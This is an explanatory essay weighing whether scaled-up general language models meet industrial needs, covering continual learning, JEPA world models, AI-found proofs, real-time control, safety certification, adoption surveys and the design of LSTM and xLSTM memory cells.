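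### Learning after deployment

Continual learning means that a model keeps acquiring knowledge and skills while in use, without losing those it already has. Today's language models do most of their learning before release. Sutskever thinks a superintelligence should keep learning at work, as people do. He imagines something like a brilliant fifteen-year-old who knows little but can learn any job.

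Ordinary training makes this difficult because a network stores everything in the same weights. Suppose a network has only two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. For an old input, (1, 1), it correctly gives 2. Training it only on a new input, (1, 0), whose correct output is 3, raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ unchanged because x₂ is zero. The network now gives the right answer for the new input but gives 4 for the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer for both, but training didn't find them because it no longer included the old example.

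The same thing happens in large networks. One small training step changes the loss on old data by about −η(g_old · g_new), where η is the step size and g_old and g_new are the directions in which the loss on the old and new data rises fastest. If the two directions broadly agree, learning the new material also helps with the old. If they conflict, the product is negative and the old loss rises. Pre-training largely avoids this by mixing all its data. Developers can do the same later by adding old examples to the new ones, but then they must keep the old data and pay to train on it again at every update.

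In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested a way to teach a language model new facts with less forgetting. Their model has a large table of memory slots and uses only a few of them for each token. They trained only the slots that the new text used heavily and ordinary text used rarely, then tested the model on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Its score on these questions dropped by 89% after ordinary training on the new facts, by 71% with a common method that trains only a small set of added weights, and by 11% with their method, which taught the model just as many new facts. Isolated facts are probably the easiest case, since a skill such as judging a weld may not fit into a few slots.

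*Effect of Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks* (Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues, 2022) found that larger networks with more pre-training forgot less when they moved on to new tasks. Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and have the model write notes that it reads before the next job. This already works for facts and instructions, but a transformer needs much more computation as the notes grow, and notes are a poor way to pass on dexterity.

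Hochreiter's proposal for robots is similar. In the August 2026 talk that Maier announced, he argued that they need a working memory for the current situation and an episodic memory of past experience, so that they can recognise a familiar context and adapt. In 2022 he had recommended modern Hopfield networks for long-term memory. Such a network compares the current input with every stored pattern and returns a blend of the most similar ones. Hochreiter and colleagues had shown in 2020 that this is the same operation as the transformer's attention, so at least this part of his proposal uses the central mechanism of the models he wants to move beyond.

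Continual learning would also affect how many kinds of AI are used in industry. Sutskever expects even general learners to specialise, because a company that has spent heavily on mastering one field has little reason to repeat what a rival has learned in another. Patel objected that a single company could have copies of one model learn every job. Even if Sutskever is right, the many specialists would share the same learning algorithm, whereas Hochreiter predicts a variety of methods.

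Scale would be enough here if a general model, with only longer notes and routine retraining, could do a job about as well as an experienced employee after months in one workplace, and keep its other skills. One-off tests cannot show this because they do not measure whether a model improves at the same job over time.

### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, makes the most technical case against relying on LLMs. In January 2026 he warned that the industry was heading for a "dead end", according to NYU Courant's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he said in April that LLMs were not the future of AI and that human-like intelligence required a new approach. He has a stake in this because he left Meta to found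 a company that pursues his alternative.

*Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) argues that predicting text works well because the number of possible words is finite. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can calculate a probability for each of them. Doing the same for every possible video frame is infeasible, because even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions. Much of the next frame also cannot be inferred from the previous ones. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error shows a faint ball in both places, which never happens.

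This shows that nobody can list the probabilities of all possible frames, but a model may not need such a list. There are also astronomically many possible pages of text, and LLMs generate text by predicting one token at a time. Developers have tried the same with small squares of video, and diffusion models produce images by gradually removing noise. LeCun replies that cutting video into tokens "doesn't work that well". That is a judgment about results so far and doesn't prove that the approach must fail.

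His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder E turns the current input x and the later input y into shorter lists of numbers, E(x) and E(y), and a predictor P tries to work out the second from the first. If a is an action taken in between, training reduces

loss = ‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

Because training adjusts the encoder as well as the predictor, the encoder can learn to leave out details that nobody could predict. LeCun compares this to the gas law PV = nRT, which predicts the pressure of a gas and ignores the positions of its molecules. But the encoder could also leave out everything. If it gives the same numbers for every input, the predictor is always right and the loss is zero, but the system has learned nothing. Researchers call this collapse and prevent it by, for example, computing E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder, or penalising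 encodings that do not spread out.

With actions included, the system is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from the present state and an action. It can plan by simulating many sequences of actions and choosing the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal. LeCun says a pure LLM does no such search. He accepts that some newer systems search by generating many candidates and having a second network choose among them, but he no longer counts these as pure LLMs.

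The best-known test is V-JEPA 2, which Mido Assran and colleagues at Meta published in June 2025. They trained an encoder on more than a million hours of internet video and then a predictor on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms. Without further training, the system controlled arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the robot video. Given a picture of the goal, it picked up unfamiliar objects and correctly placed them in 65% to 80% of attempts. It needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, compared with four minutes for a model from Nvidia that predicts the video itself. The result is impressive for so little robot data, and the comparison supports LeCun's view that predicting pixels is wasteful. But a factory could not use an arm that pauses for 16 seconds before each movement and drops or misplaces at least one object in five.

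Planning has since become faster. Lucas Maes and colleagues, including LeCun, reported in *LeWorldModel* (2026) that a JEPA with about 15 million parameters, which trains on one graphics chip in a few hours, planned up to 48 times faster than world models built on large pre-trained encoders and did about as well on a range of simulated control tasks. Progress in understanding physics has been slower. Meta released IntPhys 2 alongside V-JEPA 2 to test whether models can tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. People were almost always right, while the video models, including V-JEPA 2, did little better than guessing.

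Hochreiter shares LeCun's diagnosis. According to stol.it, his example was a self-driving car that cannot decide whether to drive over a plastic bag, because the system has not learned that anything the wind can carry must be light. The example is not ideal, since LLMs are trained on text that says wind carries light things. The difficulty is connecting such knowledge with what a camera records. In *A New Phase, Not a Full Circle*, Andreas Hotho, a data scientist at the University of Würzburg, described the reverse problem to Elena Müller. A world model trained on video would have to relearn everything that people have written down, or somehow merge it with what it learned from the footage, and he is not sure this will be easy. He also doubts that physical experience is strictly necessary, because blind people understand the world without seeing it.

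JEPA is a new method, but it still relies on scale. V-JEPA 2 depends on pre-training with a vast amount of data, and LeCun hopes for generic encoders that developers can pre-train broadly and then adapt to a particular experiment. His objection is to what LLMs predict. The right test would give a joint-embedding model and a model that predicts pixels or text the same data and compute, at several sizes, and compare them on physical prediction and on robots handling unfamiliar objects. If the joint-embedding model's advantage disappeared as both models grew, scale would suffice and LeCun's objection would concern only efficiency. A growing advantage would mean that he had found a real limit to predicting pixels or text.

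### Reasoning

Reasoning here means reaching conclusions, including new ones, through steps that each follow from earlier ones. Hochreiter describes LLMs as knowledge representation, which implies that they mainly store and retrieve what people have written. The description of a podcast interview with him, Metacast's *LSTM* (2025), calls reasoning "a critical missing piece" in current AI.

His remark that chatbots cannot think logically came just before the February 2025 launch of Bilateral AI, the Austrian research programme he heads. The programme combines symbolic AI with sub-symbolic AI, which learns from data, according to JKU's *AI Made in Austria*. Six institutions take part, according to VCLA's *AI made in Austria*, and the slides from JKU Linz list 35 key researchers in fields from machine learning to automated logic. The programme has €33 million for five years, about a twentieth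 of what the compute for training Grok 4 may have cost, and a good evaluation could extend it to ten years and €70 million. It aims to build a "broad AI" that can make complex plans, such as how to renovate a house cheaply and with little harm to the environment.

Combining symbolic AI with neural networks should let each make up for a weakness in the other. Symbolic AI dominated the field for about three decades, and heise's *Is symbolic AI more relevant than ever?* says it failed because it was brittle and scaled poorly, since nobody could enter enough rules by hand to cover the real world. Neural networks learn their own patterns, but TU Wien CAIML argues for the programme on the grounds that nobody can conclusively explain how they arrive at an answer. Belle and Marcus argue in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* that scaling is not enough and that large models still have trouble with reliable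 symbolic reasoning.

It is much less clear what would count as combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. The definition of neuro-symbolic AI is blurry, according to Scientific American, and Marcus himself calls it "a very large universe". In the loosest sense, the combination already exists. Hotho, a researcher interviewed by the German Informatics Society, observes that current assistants contain a lot of rule-based functionality. Someone who wanted the shortest route through many cities once had to program the search, but can now ask an LLM to write and run the program. Hotho expects such tools to improve and thinks it very unlikely that LLMs will replace symbolic reasoning altogether. He thinks the models can't keep track of a problem that involves too many relationships, and that solving this within the network would require making it even bigger.

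Three results from the autumn of 2026 severely test these doubts. The first concerns 3-SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Trying every choice takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method needs at least 2^(δn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed δ above zero. In October, OpenAI's AI disproved it with a proof checked by the program Lean, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own disproof in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input. In the new algorithms, the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. The larger question of whether P equals NP remains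 open.

In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discussed in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The statement concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, the minus signs allow shortcuts that keep the determinant easy to compute. The proofs settle a question open since the late 1970s by showing that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

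On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded operator (a kind of linear map from a space to itself) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. The paper constructs an operator that does not. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found the argument and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

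These results refute the claim that systems built on LLMs cannot reason logically. They also refute the simple version of the database comparison, because the 3-SAT algorithm did not appear in any human writing, and a large body of research rested on the assumption that no such algorithm existed. Even if the models only recombined known techniques, most mathematicians do the same, and a definition of retrieval broad enough to cover new proofs of decades-old problems excludes nothing.

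A better reply from a supporter of Bilateral AI is that Lean is itself a symbolic program, so the combination of neural and symbolic methods deserves the credit. This is partly true, especially if such checkers also supplied rewards in training. But a checker only accepts or rejects a proof, and the neural network did the harder work of finding one. The proofs also support scaling only in the broad sense, since the reasoning of leading models comes from more than pre-training.

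The results provide almost no evidence about the other three abilities that larger models are said to lack. A model that has read most published mathematics has not learned from little data, and one that finds a proof does not necessarily remember it for the next problem. None of the results required knowledge of physical objects. They also don't show how well a model performs when no program can check its work, such as when an engineer asks why a turbine vibrates.

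Results in mathematics now largely show that scale is sufficient, at least in the broad sense. The test for reasoning in general would be to give models a long series of diagnoses or plans with many interacting conditions, without symbolic tools, and grade their answers by what happened afterwards. If accuracy held up as the number of conditions grew, and larger models could handle more of them, Hotho's doubt would be largely answered, as Hochreiter's has been. If accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of conditions whatever the model's size, there would be good reason to build the rules in. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT quoted by Scientific American, is impatient with the dispute and will use "anything that makes my robots better".

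## What industrial use demands of an AI model

Hochreiter's third premise is that industry makes demands that scaled-up general models do not meet. Proofs of famous theorems are little evidence against this premise, because a proof does not have to arrive within a hundredth of a second. He named most of the demands in Bosch Rexroth's *TiRex*, a podcast interview about NXAI's forecasting model. He said a model at the machine has to be fast enough to intervene and small enough to fit, because "you cannot put a big computer besides your machinery". It also has to work with numbers, keep track of hidden conditions and cope with little training data. He was promoting a product with these properties, so the list needs checking. Physics and safety rules add two more demands.

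| Demand | Why it arises | Can a large general model meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| An answer within a fixed time | The machine keeps moving while the model calculates | Not in fast control, but yes where there are minutes to spare |
| Small memory and low power | The computer sits inside a pump, drive or robot arm | Only on larger devices after compression, or over a network |
| Numerical readings | Sensors produce numbers, often thousands a second | Mostly by running a program that summarises them |
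| Hidden conditions | Sensors cannot reach everything that matters | In slow tasks, if a program keeps the record |
| Few examples of faults | Well-run plants rarely fail | Often |
| Respect for physical laws | An impossible forecast can lead to a harmful action | Only with a separate check |
| Evidence for certification | Failures can injure people | No |

### A controller with 40 milliseconds

Some of the strictest deadlines are in motion control, for which *Service requirements for cyber-physical control applications in vertical domains*, from the mobile network standards body 3GPP, lists cycles of 0.5 to 2 milliseconds. A controller must also meet its deadlines consistently, not just on average. One that decides 100 times a second makes 8.64 million decisions a day, so if 99.9% are on time, 8,640 are late.

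A drive is the set of electronics that feeds current to a motor. If the motor jams, the current surges and the drive's power transistors heat up. If, for example, the transistors are at 120 °C, fail above 150 °C and warm by half a degree per millisecond, they will fail in 60 milliseconds. If reading the sensor and cutting the current take a total of 20 milliseconds, a model has 40 milliseconds to recognise the problem.

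A small network on the device can do this. In *MLPerf Tiny Benchmark* (2021), Banbury, Reddi and colleagues timed a detector of abnormal machine sounds on a microcontroller, a cheap computer on a single chip. Each check took about 10 milliseconds. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input x into a few numbers and then rebuilds an approximation x̂ from them. Because it was trained only on normal sounds, it rebuilds abnormal ones badly, and a large error ‖x − x̂‖² triggers an alarm.

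A large model in a data centre is much too slow. In 2025, the MLPerf Inference benchmark's interactive test of a 70-billion-parameter language model allowed up to 450 milliseconds for the first token and 40 for each further one. That is quick for a chatbot, but the transistors would have failed long before the first token arrived. The test also excludes network delay. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the round trip to a data centre 1,000 kilometres away would use up 10 of the 40 milliseconds even if the model answered instantly.

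Compression brings a general model closer to meeting the deadline. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up 3.5 gigabytes, and the computer has to read all 3.5 to generate each token. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a board for robots that draws up to 60 watts, reads about 205 gigabytes a second, so each token takes at least 17 milliseconds. The model could generate two tokens before the deadline if processing the input took almost no time. That might be enough for a one-word alarm, but not for the long reasoning behind much of the recent progress in AI.

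The example also shows a weakness in premise 3. An engineer would not leave this emergency stop to a neural network of any size, because a simple circuit that trips at a set temperature reacts in microseconds. Forecasts are useful earlier, when there is usually more time. In Hochreiter's example, a device running TiRex predicts that an industrial process will become too hot, and the controller turns the process down. If a chemical reactor warms by 1 °C a minute and has 30 °C to spare, the forecast can take several minutes. A remote model would then be fast enough, provided the plant had a safe fallback for a broken connection.

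Speed is therefore a reason to use a small neural network only where a fixed rule is too crude and a remote model is too slow. This is true of a robot catching a slipping part, but not of many processes that heat up slowly.

### Memory, sensors and hidden conditions

The microcontroller in the sound test had 2 megabytes of storage. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 500 megabytes at 4 bits per parameter, or 250 times as much. Compression cannot shrink the model that far. A manufacturer can afford a bigger computer in a large press, but not in every pump and valve.

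Sensors create a different problem because they produce so much data. To capture a vibration, a sensor must take more than two readings per cycle of the highest frequency of interest. Case Western Reserve University's recordings of faulty bearings, which researchers often use to test fault detectors, contain 12,000 readings a second. If a language model read them as text at three tokens per reading, one bearing would produce 36,000 tokens a second and fill a million-token context in 28 seconds. A general model can avoid this by writing a program that calculates the strength of each frequency, then reading only the results. This works well for a weekly inspection but badly for a machine that must react immediately.

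Hochreiter said in the interview that the important difference between industrial readings and text is that the readings often come from a complex system with a hidden state. He thinks numbers and text differ little as sequences. His example of such a system was a river. Rain may run straight into it, lie on the hills as snow or fill underground basins, so the same rainfall can cause a flood one week and not another. A forecaster has to keep track of how full these stores are, although no gauge measures them.

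He also said that traditional statistical methods handle this poorly because they only average recent values or extend a trend. That is fair to simple forecasting formulas but not to control engineering, which has estimated hidden states since Rudolf Kalman published his filter in 1960. At each step, a Kalman filter predicts the hidden quantity from a model of the system and then corrects the prediction:

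new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K lies between 0 and 1 in this simple case and is larger when the sensor is more trustworthy. If the filter predicts 80 °C, the sensor shows 84 °C and K is 0.25, the new estimate is 81 °C. The calculation can run on the smallest chips. Learned models have an advantage where nobody can write down a good enough model of the system, as with soil and snow across a river basin.

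Large language models are poorly suited to keeping such a record. In the 2025 tests by Sinha and colleagues, the best model added up 2,176 words' worth of numbers with acceptable accuracy. A controller that updates its estimate 100 times a second makes that many updates in about 22 seconds. An ordinary program can keep the record all day without error, and a general model can write that program. Whether a recurrent network keeps it better than a transformer depends on the network's design.

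### Rare faults and physical limits

Large pre-trained models help with rare faults. In Bosch Rexroth's *AI models are business models*, an older interview, Hochreiter described work with the company Anyline on a system that reads smeared or badly lit numbers. Because the system had learned from many earlier images, two new examples might be enough for each new customer, instead of 1,000. He wanted to do the same for production lines, where many products and processes are similar. In the TiRex interview, he credited large language models with the idea of putting a new customer's data into the context instead of retraining, so industrial AI borrows from the scale-up to meet this demand.

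Detecting faults in production is harder than recognising them in a test, because faults in production are rare. Suppose that one part in 10,000 is defective, and that a detector catches every defect but also rejects 1% of good parts. In a batch of 10,000, it would raise about 101 alarms, only one of them real, and inspectors would soon ignore it. For half the alarms to be real, the detector must wrongly reject no more than about one good part in 10,000.

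The scarcity of recorded faults also limits what a manufacturer can prove. If a plant has recorded ten faults of one kind and the detector catches all ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because a detector with that rate would catch ten in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Pre-training on other data may improve the detector, but the manufacturer would still need more recorded faults to prove a higher rate.

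Engineers can check a model's forecasts against physical laws. A 10-kilowatt heater in a tank with 100 kilograms of water can raise the temperature by at most P/(mc) = 10,000/(100 × 4,186), or about 0.024 °C a second, which is 1.4 °C a minute. A forecast of 5 °C in the next minute must be wrong unless heat is coming from somewhere else. The usual training of a neural network does not rule out such a forecast, however many parameters the network has. But a few lines of code can reject it, so simple laws are not a reason to prefer one network over another. Laws that govern every point of a moving fluid are much harder to enforce.

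### Reliability and certification

Large general models still often give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

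These rates are shares of the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means it gets about 24 wrong and declines to answer the other 16, while a rate of 4% means it gets fewer than two wrong. The spread suggests that guessing depends heavily on how developers train a model and is not an unavoidable result of its size. This matters in a factory because a model that declines to answer can pass the case to a technician. But factual questions are a poor substitute for sensor data, and even 4% is far from what safety engineers require.

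The main standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, IEC 61508, defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that runs continuously, level 2 allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and level 3 less than one per ten million. If these failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To rule out a rate of one per million hours with 95% confidence, a manufacturer therefore needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand machines running day and night would take 125 days to reach that total, and nearly three and a half years to reach the thirty million hours needed for level 3.

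Any change to the model restarts the count, a serious obstacle for hosted models that providers replace every few months. Because testing alone takes so long, the standard relies heavily on evidence of how engineers specified, wrote and reviewed the software. This approach suits software made of readable rules much better than a model with billions of weights. For any level above the lowest, the standard's 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults.

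A small network has some advantages here. A manufacturer can freeze it for the life of the machine. If its input is three readings, each rounded to 100 levels, engineers can test all one million possible inputs, whereas a 1,000-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^5,000 possible versions. Hochreiter's recurrent networks lose much of this advantage because they use memory to track a hidden condition. Their output therefore depends on all earlier inputs as well as the current one, which makes exhaustive testing harder.

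Engineers can put any model, large or small, behind a simple certified system that overrides it when a temperature, speed or distance passes a limit. The model can then improve how the machine runs without safety depending on it. This removes much of the certification problem equally for general and specialised models.

### How much industry uses AI

If general models fit industry badly, factories should use them less than offices do. American surveys broadly show this, though their headline numbers are hard to compare. On 4 December, *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the latest Census Bureau figures, in which 25.0% of business establishments used AI and 28.2% expected to use it within six months. The share using AI had been between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest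 AI Users* (2026).

Longer trends are unreliable because the question has changed. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business used AI in producing goods or services. It now asks about any business function. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% by February 2026. Following an executive order, the survey has also called AI "Super Intelligence" since 19 October 2026, which may confuse some respondents. The old wording was better for judging industrial AI, since a foundry that uses a chatbot only for emails now counts as a user.

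Digit's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* puts use among manufacturers at 13.9% in February 2026. It compares figures from before and after the change of wording, so part of the growth it reports comes from the new wording. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (2026), by McElheran, Yang and colleagues, uses a different survey and reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 American plants already used some AI in 2021, though most used it lightly. That survey was mandatory and counted plants, whereas only about a tenth of businesses responded to the Census Bureau's supplement on AI. The unit matters even more in a comparison by the Federal Reserve (2026). In late 2025, one survey found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, while another, which gave more weight to firms with more employees, found 78%.

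The most useful evidence is about what firms use AI for. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 52% of businesses that had adopted AI used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development and 41% in IT. Production, distribution and sourcing were among the functions least likely to use it. This fits premise 3 well, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that a firm can try a writing assistant in an afternoon but has to stop a production line to change it.

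### Weak returns

Many firms that use AI earn little from it so far. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), published in August, reports McKinsey's annual survey, in which 37% of respondents credited AI with some effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only about 6% attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant. Yet 80% said AI had made them personally more productive. These figures reflect managers' opinions, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, rightly warns that the 37% is not an estimate of what profits would have been without AI.

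Other surveys also found a small effect. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years, though 69% of the firms used AI. The AI100 panel based its verdict on AI's payoff on a similar observation. According to Constantin, it found no economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns.

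Light use explains some of this. The executives in Yotzov's survey used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they achieved in that time, their output over a 40-hour week would rise by less than 4%. Stanford HAI reports much larger gains in particular tasks, such as 14% to 15% in customer support and 26% in software development, and finds them largest where managers can easily monitor the output.

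These figures don't show whether the technique is wrong, because most of them pool factories with banks and law firms. The best evidence on factories comes from *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, in which McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) combined Census surveys for 2017 and 2021 with performance data on tens of thousands of manufacturing businesses. After they controlled for many other features of the plant, a one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. When they tried to isolate the causal effect, they estimated a loss of about 44%, but only for plants on the margin of adopting, and they do not consider it typical.

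The losses arose partly because plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and reduced their workforce. Older plants lost the most, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as the close monitoring typical of lean manufacturing. Over the four years, early adopters grew faster than other firms, and young firms among them gained the most. This comparison leaves out firms that did not survive, so it somewhat overstates AI's benefits.

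The study ended before ChatGPT's release, so the plants must have used mostly specialised systems for tasks such as forecasting and visual inspection. This matters for Hochreiter's argument because, if specialised AI also caused losses at first, weak early returns are not a sign that general models in particular are the wrong tool. In an MIT Sloan article, McElheran drew the practical lesson that "AI isn't plug-and-play".

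### The electric motor

Economists have seen such a delay before. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Edison built generating stations in New York and London in 1881, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

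The reason was how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the motion to every machine. Factories had several floors stacked around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed, according to History News Network. An owner who replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor kept all these limitations.

The large gains required a small motor on each machine. Suppose that a shaft and its belts waste 20 kilowatts and that each of twenty machines uses 4. When all the machines run, the waste is 20 of 100 kilowatts, but when only two run, it is 20 of 28. Separate motors remove the shaft, so idle machines use no power. More importantly, the owner can arrange the machines in the order the work requires. Newport, in *On the Dynamo and Email*, stresses David's point that this now obvious arrangement took decades to arrive.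 David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date the resulting surge in American manufacturing productivity to the years after the First World War, about four decades after Edison's stations.

The parallel with electricity supports those who blame weak returns on slow reorganisation. McKinsey's most successful respondents redesign their workflows around AI instead of adding it to existing ones, and the losses in the plants McElheran studied look like a result of reorganising. But a technology that will never produce good returns also shows weak ones in its early years, so believers can always use the parallel to ask for more time. David already knew that electricity had succeeded when he explained its slow start, but nobody yet knows whether AI will.

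A fair test would follow similar plants that adopt either general or specialised models and reorganise to different degrees. If poor fit is the main problem, plants with specialised models should gain sooner, even without much reorganisation. If the main problem is slow reorganisation, plants that reorganise more should gain more, whichever model they use. McElheran's results fit the second explanation somewhat better, but her data cannot be used to compare the two kinds of model.

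The history also partly supports Hochreiter, since the gains came when factories replaced one central engine with many small motors beside the machines. But those motors drew their power from central stations, which kept growing. Large and small machines developed together, and each made the other more useful. Something similar could happen in AI if large general models design, program and supervise the small networks that run on the factory floor.

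## Recurrent networks with fixed memory and their use in forecasting

Hochreiter's fourth premise is that other techniques meet industry's demands better than large general models. His main candidate is the recurrent network, whose memory stays the same size however long the input is, whereas a transformer's memory grows with every item it processes.

### What a transformer stores

In each layer, a transformer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens and blends their values, giving the closest matches the most weight. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software keeps them in a cache instead of computing them again.

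A standard design with 7 billion parameters has 32 layers, and each key and each value consists of 4,096 numbers. At 2 bytes per number, one token takes up

32 × 2 × 4,096 × 2 = 524,288 bytes

or about half a megabyte. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 4.3 gigabytes, and one of 131,072 tokens needs 69, about five times as much as the model's parameters. The chip also has to read the whole cache to produce each new token, so the model slows down as the text grows. Many newer transformers let several queries share one key and one value. Sharing among four cuts the cache to a quarter, but it still grows with every token.

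*xLSTM 7B* (Beck, Pöppel and colleagues, 2025), from Hochreiter's institute and company, describes a language model with about as many parameters as the transformer and a fixed memory of 134 megabytes. The transformer's cache passes that size after 256 tokens, less than a page of text. But a recurrent network can't reread the text, so it has to select what to keep in those 134 megabytes before it receives the question.

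### The LSTM's memory cell

Early recurrent networks could hardly learn from events that lay far back. During training, the signal that tells a network how to change passes backwards through the sequence, and each step multiplies it by some factor. If the factor is 0.9, only about 0.003% of the signal is left after 100 steps. Hochreiter analysed this problem in his diploma thesis in 1991, and in 1997 he and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM as a solution. In its current form, with a forget gate that others added in 2000, a memory cell updates its content like this:

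c_t = f_t c_{t−1} + i_t z_t

Here c_t is the cell's content at step t, and z_t is the new content that could be added. The cell's output is h_t = o_t ψ(c_t), where ψ is a function that keeps the content within bounds. The forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are numbers between 0 and 1, which the network calculates from the current input and its previous output. If the cell holds 2.0, the new content is 0.6, and the gates are f = 0.9 and i = 0.5, the cell then holds 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.1. With f at 1 and i at 0, the cell keeps its content unchanged for as long as necessary, and the training signal passes back through it without fading.

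LSTMs dominated text generation until the transformer arrived in 2017. *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) names three weaknesses that held them back. An LSTM struggles to replace a stored value when it finds a better one. Each cell holds only one number. And because the gates depend on the previous output, training has to go through a text one step at a time, so it can't use the parallel calculation that makes graphics chips fast.

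### Two successors, sLSTM and mLSTM

The team's answer was a pair of new cells. The first, sLSTM, still keeps one number per cell and updates c_t by the same formula, but it changes the gates and divides the output by a normaliser n_t:

n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t

h_t = o_t c_t / n_t

The input gate is now an exponential, i_t = exp(ĩ_t), where ĩ_t is the value the network calculates for it, so the gate can take any positive value. The normaliser n_t adds up the weights of everything stored so far, which makes c_t/n_t a weighted average of past contents. Suppose a cell has stored 0.2 with a weight of 1 and the next input is a much better match, 0.9. If the forget gate stays open, an input gate that can't exceed 1 would move the average to 0.55 at most. With ĩ = 3, the new weight is about 20 and the average moves to 0.87. An old LSTM could also have closed its forget gate, but it did much worse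 than the new cell in a test that required searching a sequence for the closest match to a given pattern.

Exponentials quickly become too large for a computer's usual number formats. The software therefore subtracts the same running maximum from all the exponents. This subtraction cancels out when c_t is divided by n_t, so the output doesn't change.

Like the LSTM, sLSTM has memory mixing, meaning that the gates of each cell also depend on the previous outputs of neighbouring cells. The network's response to an input can therefore depend on what is already stored in its memory. Memory mixing also means that training still has to go step by step. The team wrote special software that brought sLSTM's running time to less than twice that of mLSTM, the other new cell.

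mLSTM gives up memory mixing and replaces the single number with a table C_t:

C_t = f_t C_{t−1} + i_t v_t k_tᵀ

n_t = f_t n_{t−1} + i_t k_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ C_t q_t / max(|n_tᵀ q_t|, 1)

It uses keys, values and queries, as a transformer does. The product v_t k_tᵀ stores a value under a key, and multiplying the table by a query retrieves it. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying item by item. With two-number keys and the gates left at 1, storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and 7 under (0, 1) gives the table (5, 7), and the query (1, 0) returns 5. Storing 9 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the table to (10.4, 14.2) and the normaliser to (1.6, 1.8), so the same query returns 10.4/1.6 = 6.5 instead of 5. The third entry changes the result for the first because only two keys can be perpendicular in two dimensions. A transformer avoids this by keeping every entry separately.

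*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the memory size of an mLSTM layer as d² + d numbers, where d is the key length. For d = 512 that is 262,656 numbers, compared with 1,024 for an sLSTM layer of the same width. Because mLSTM's gates depend only on the current input, a chip can calculate them for a whole text at once and then combine the results with large matrix multiplications. This makes mLSTM as suitable for large-scale training as a transformer.

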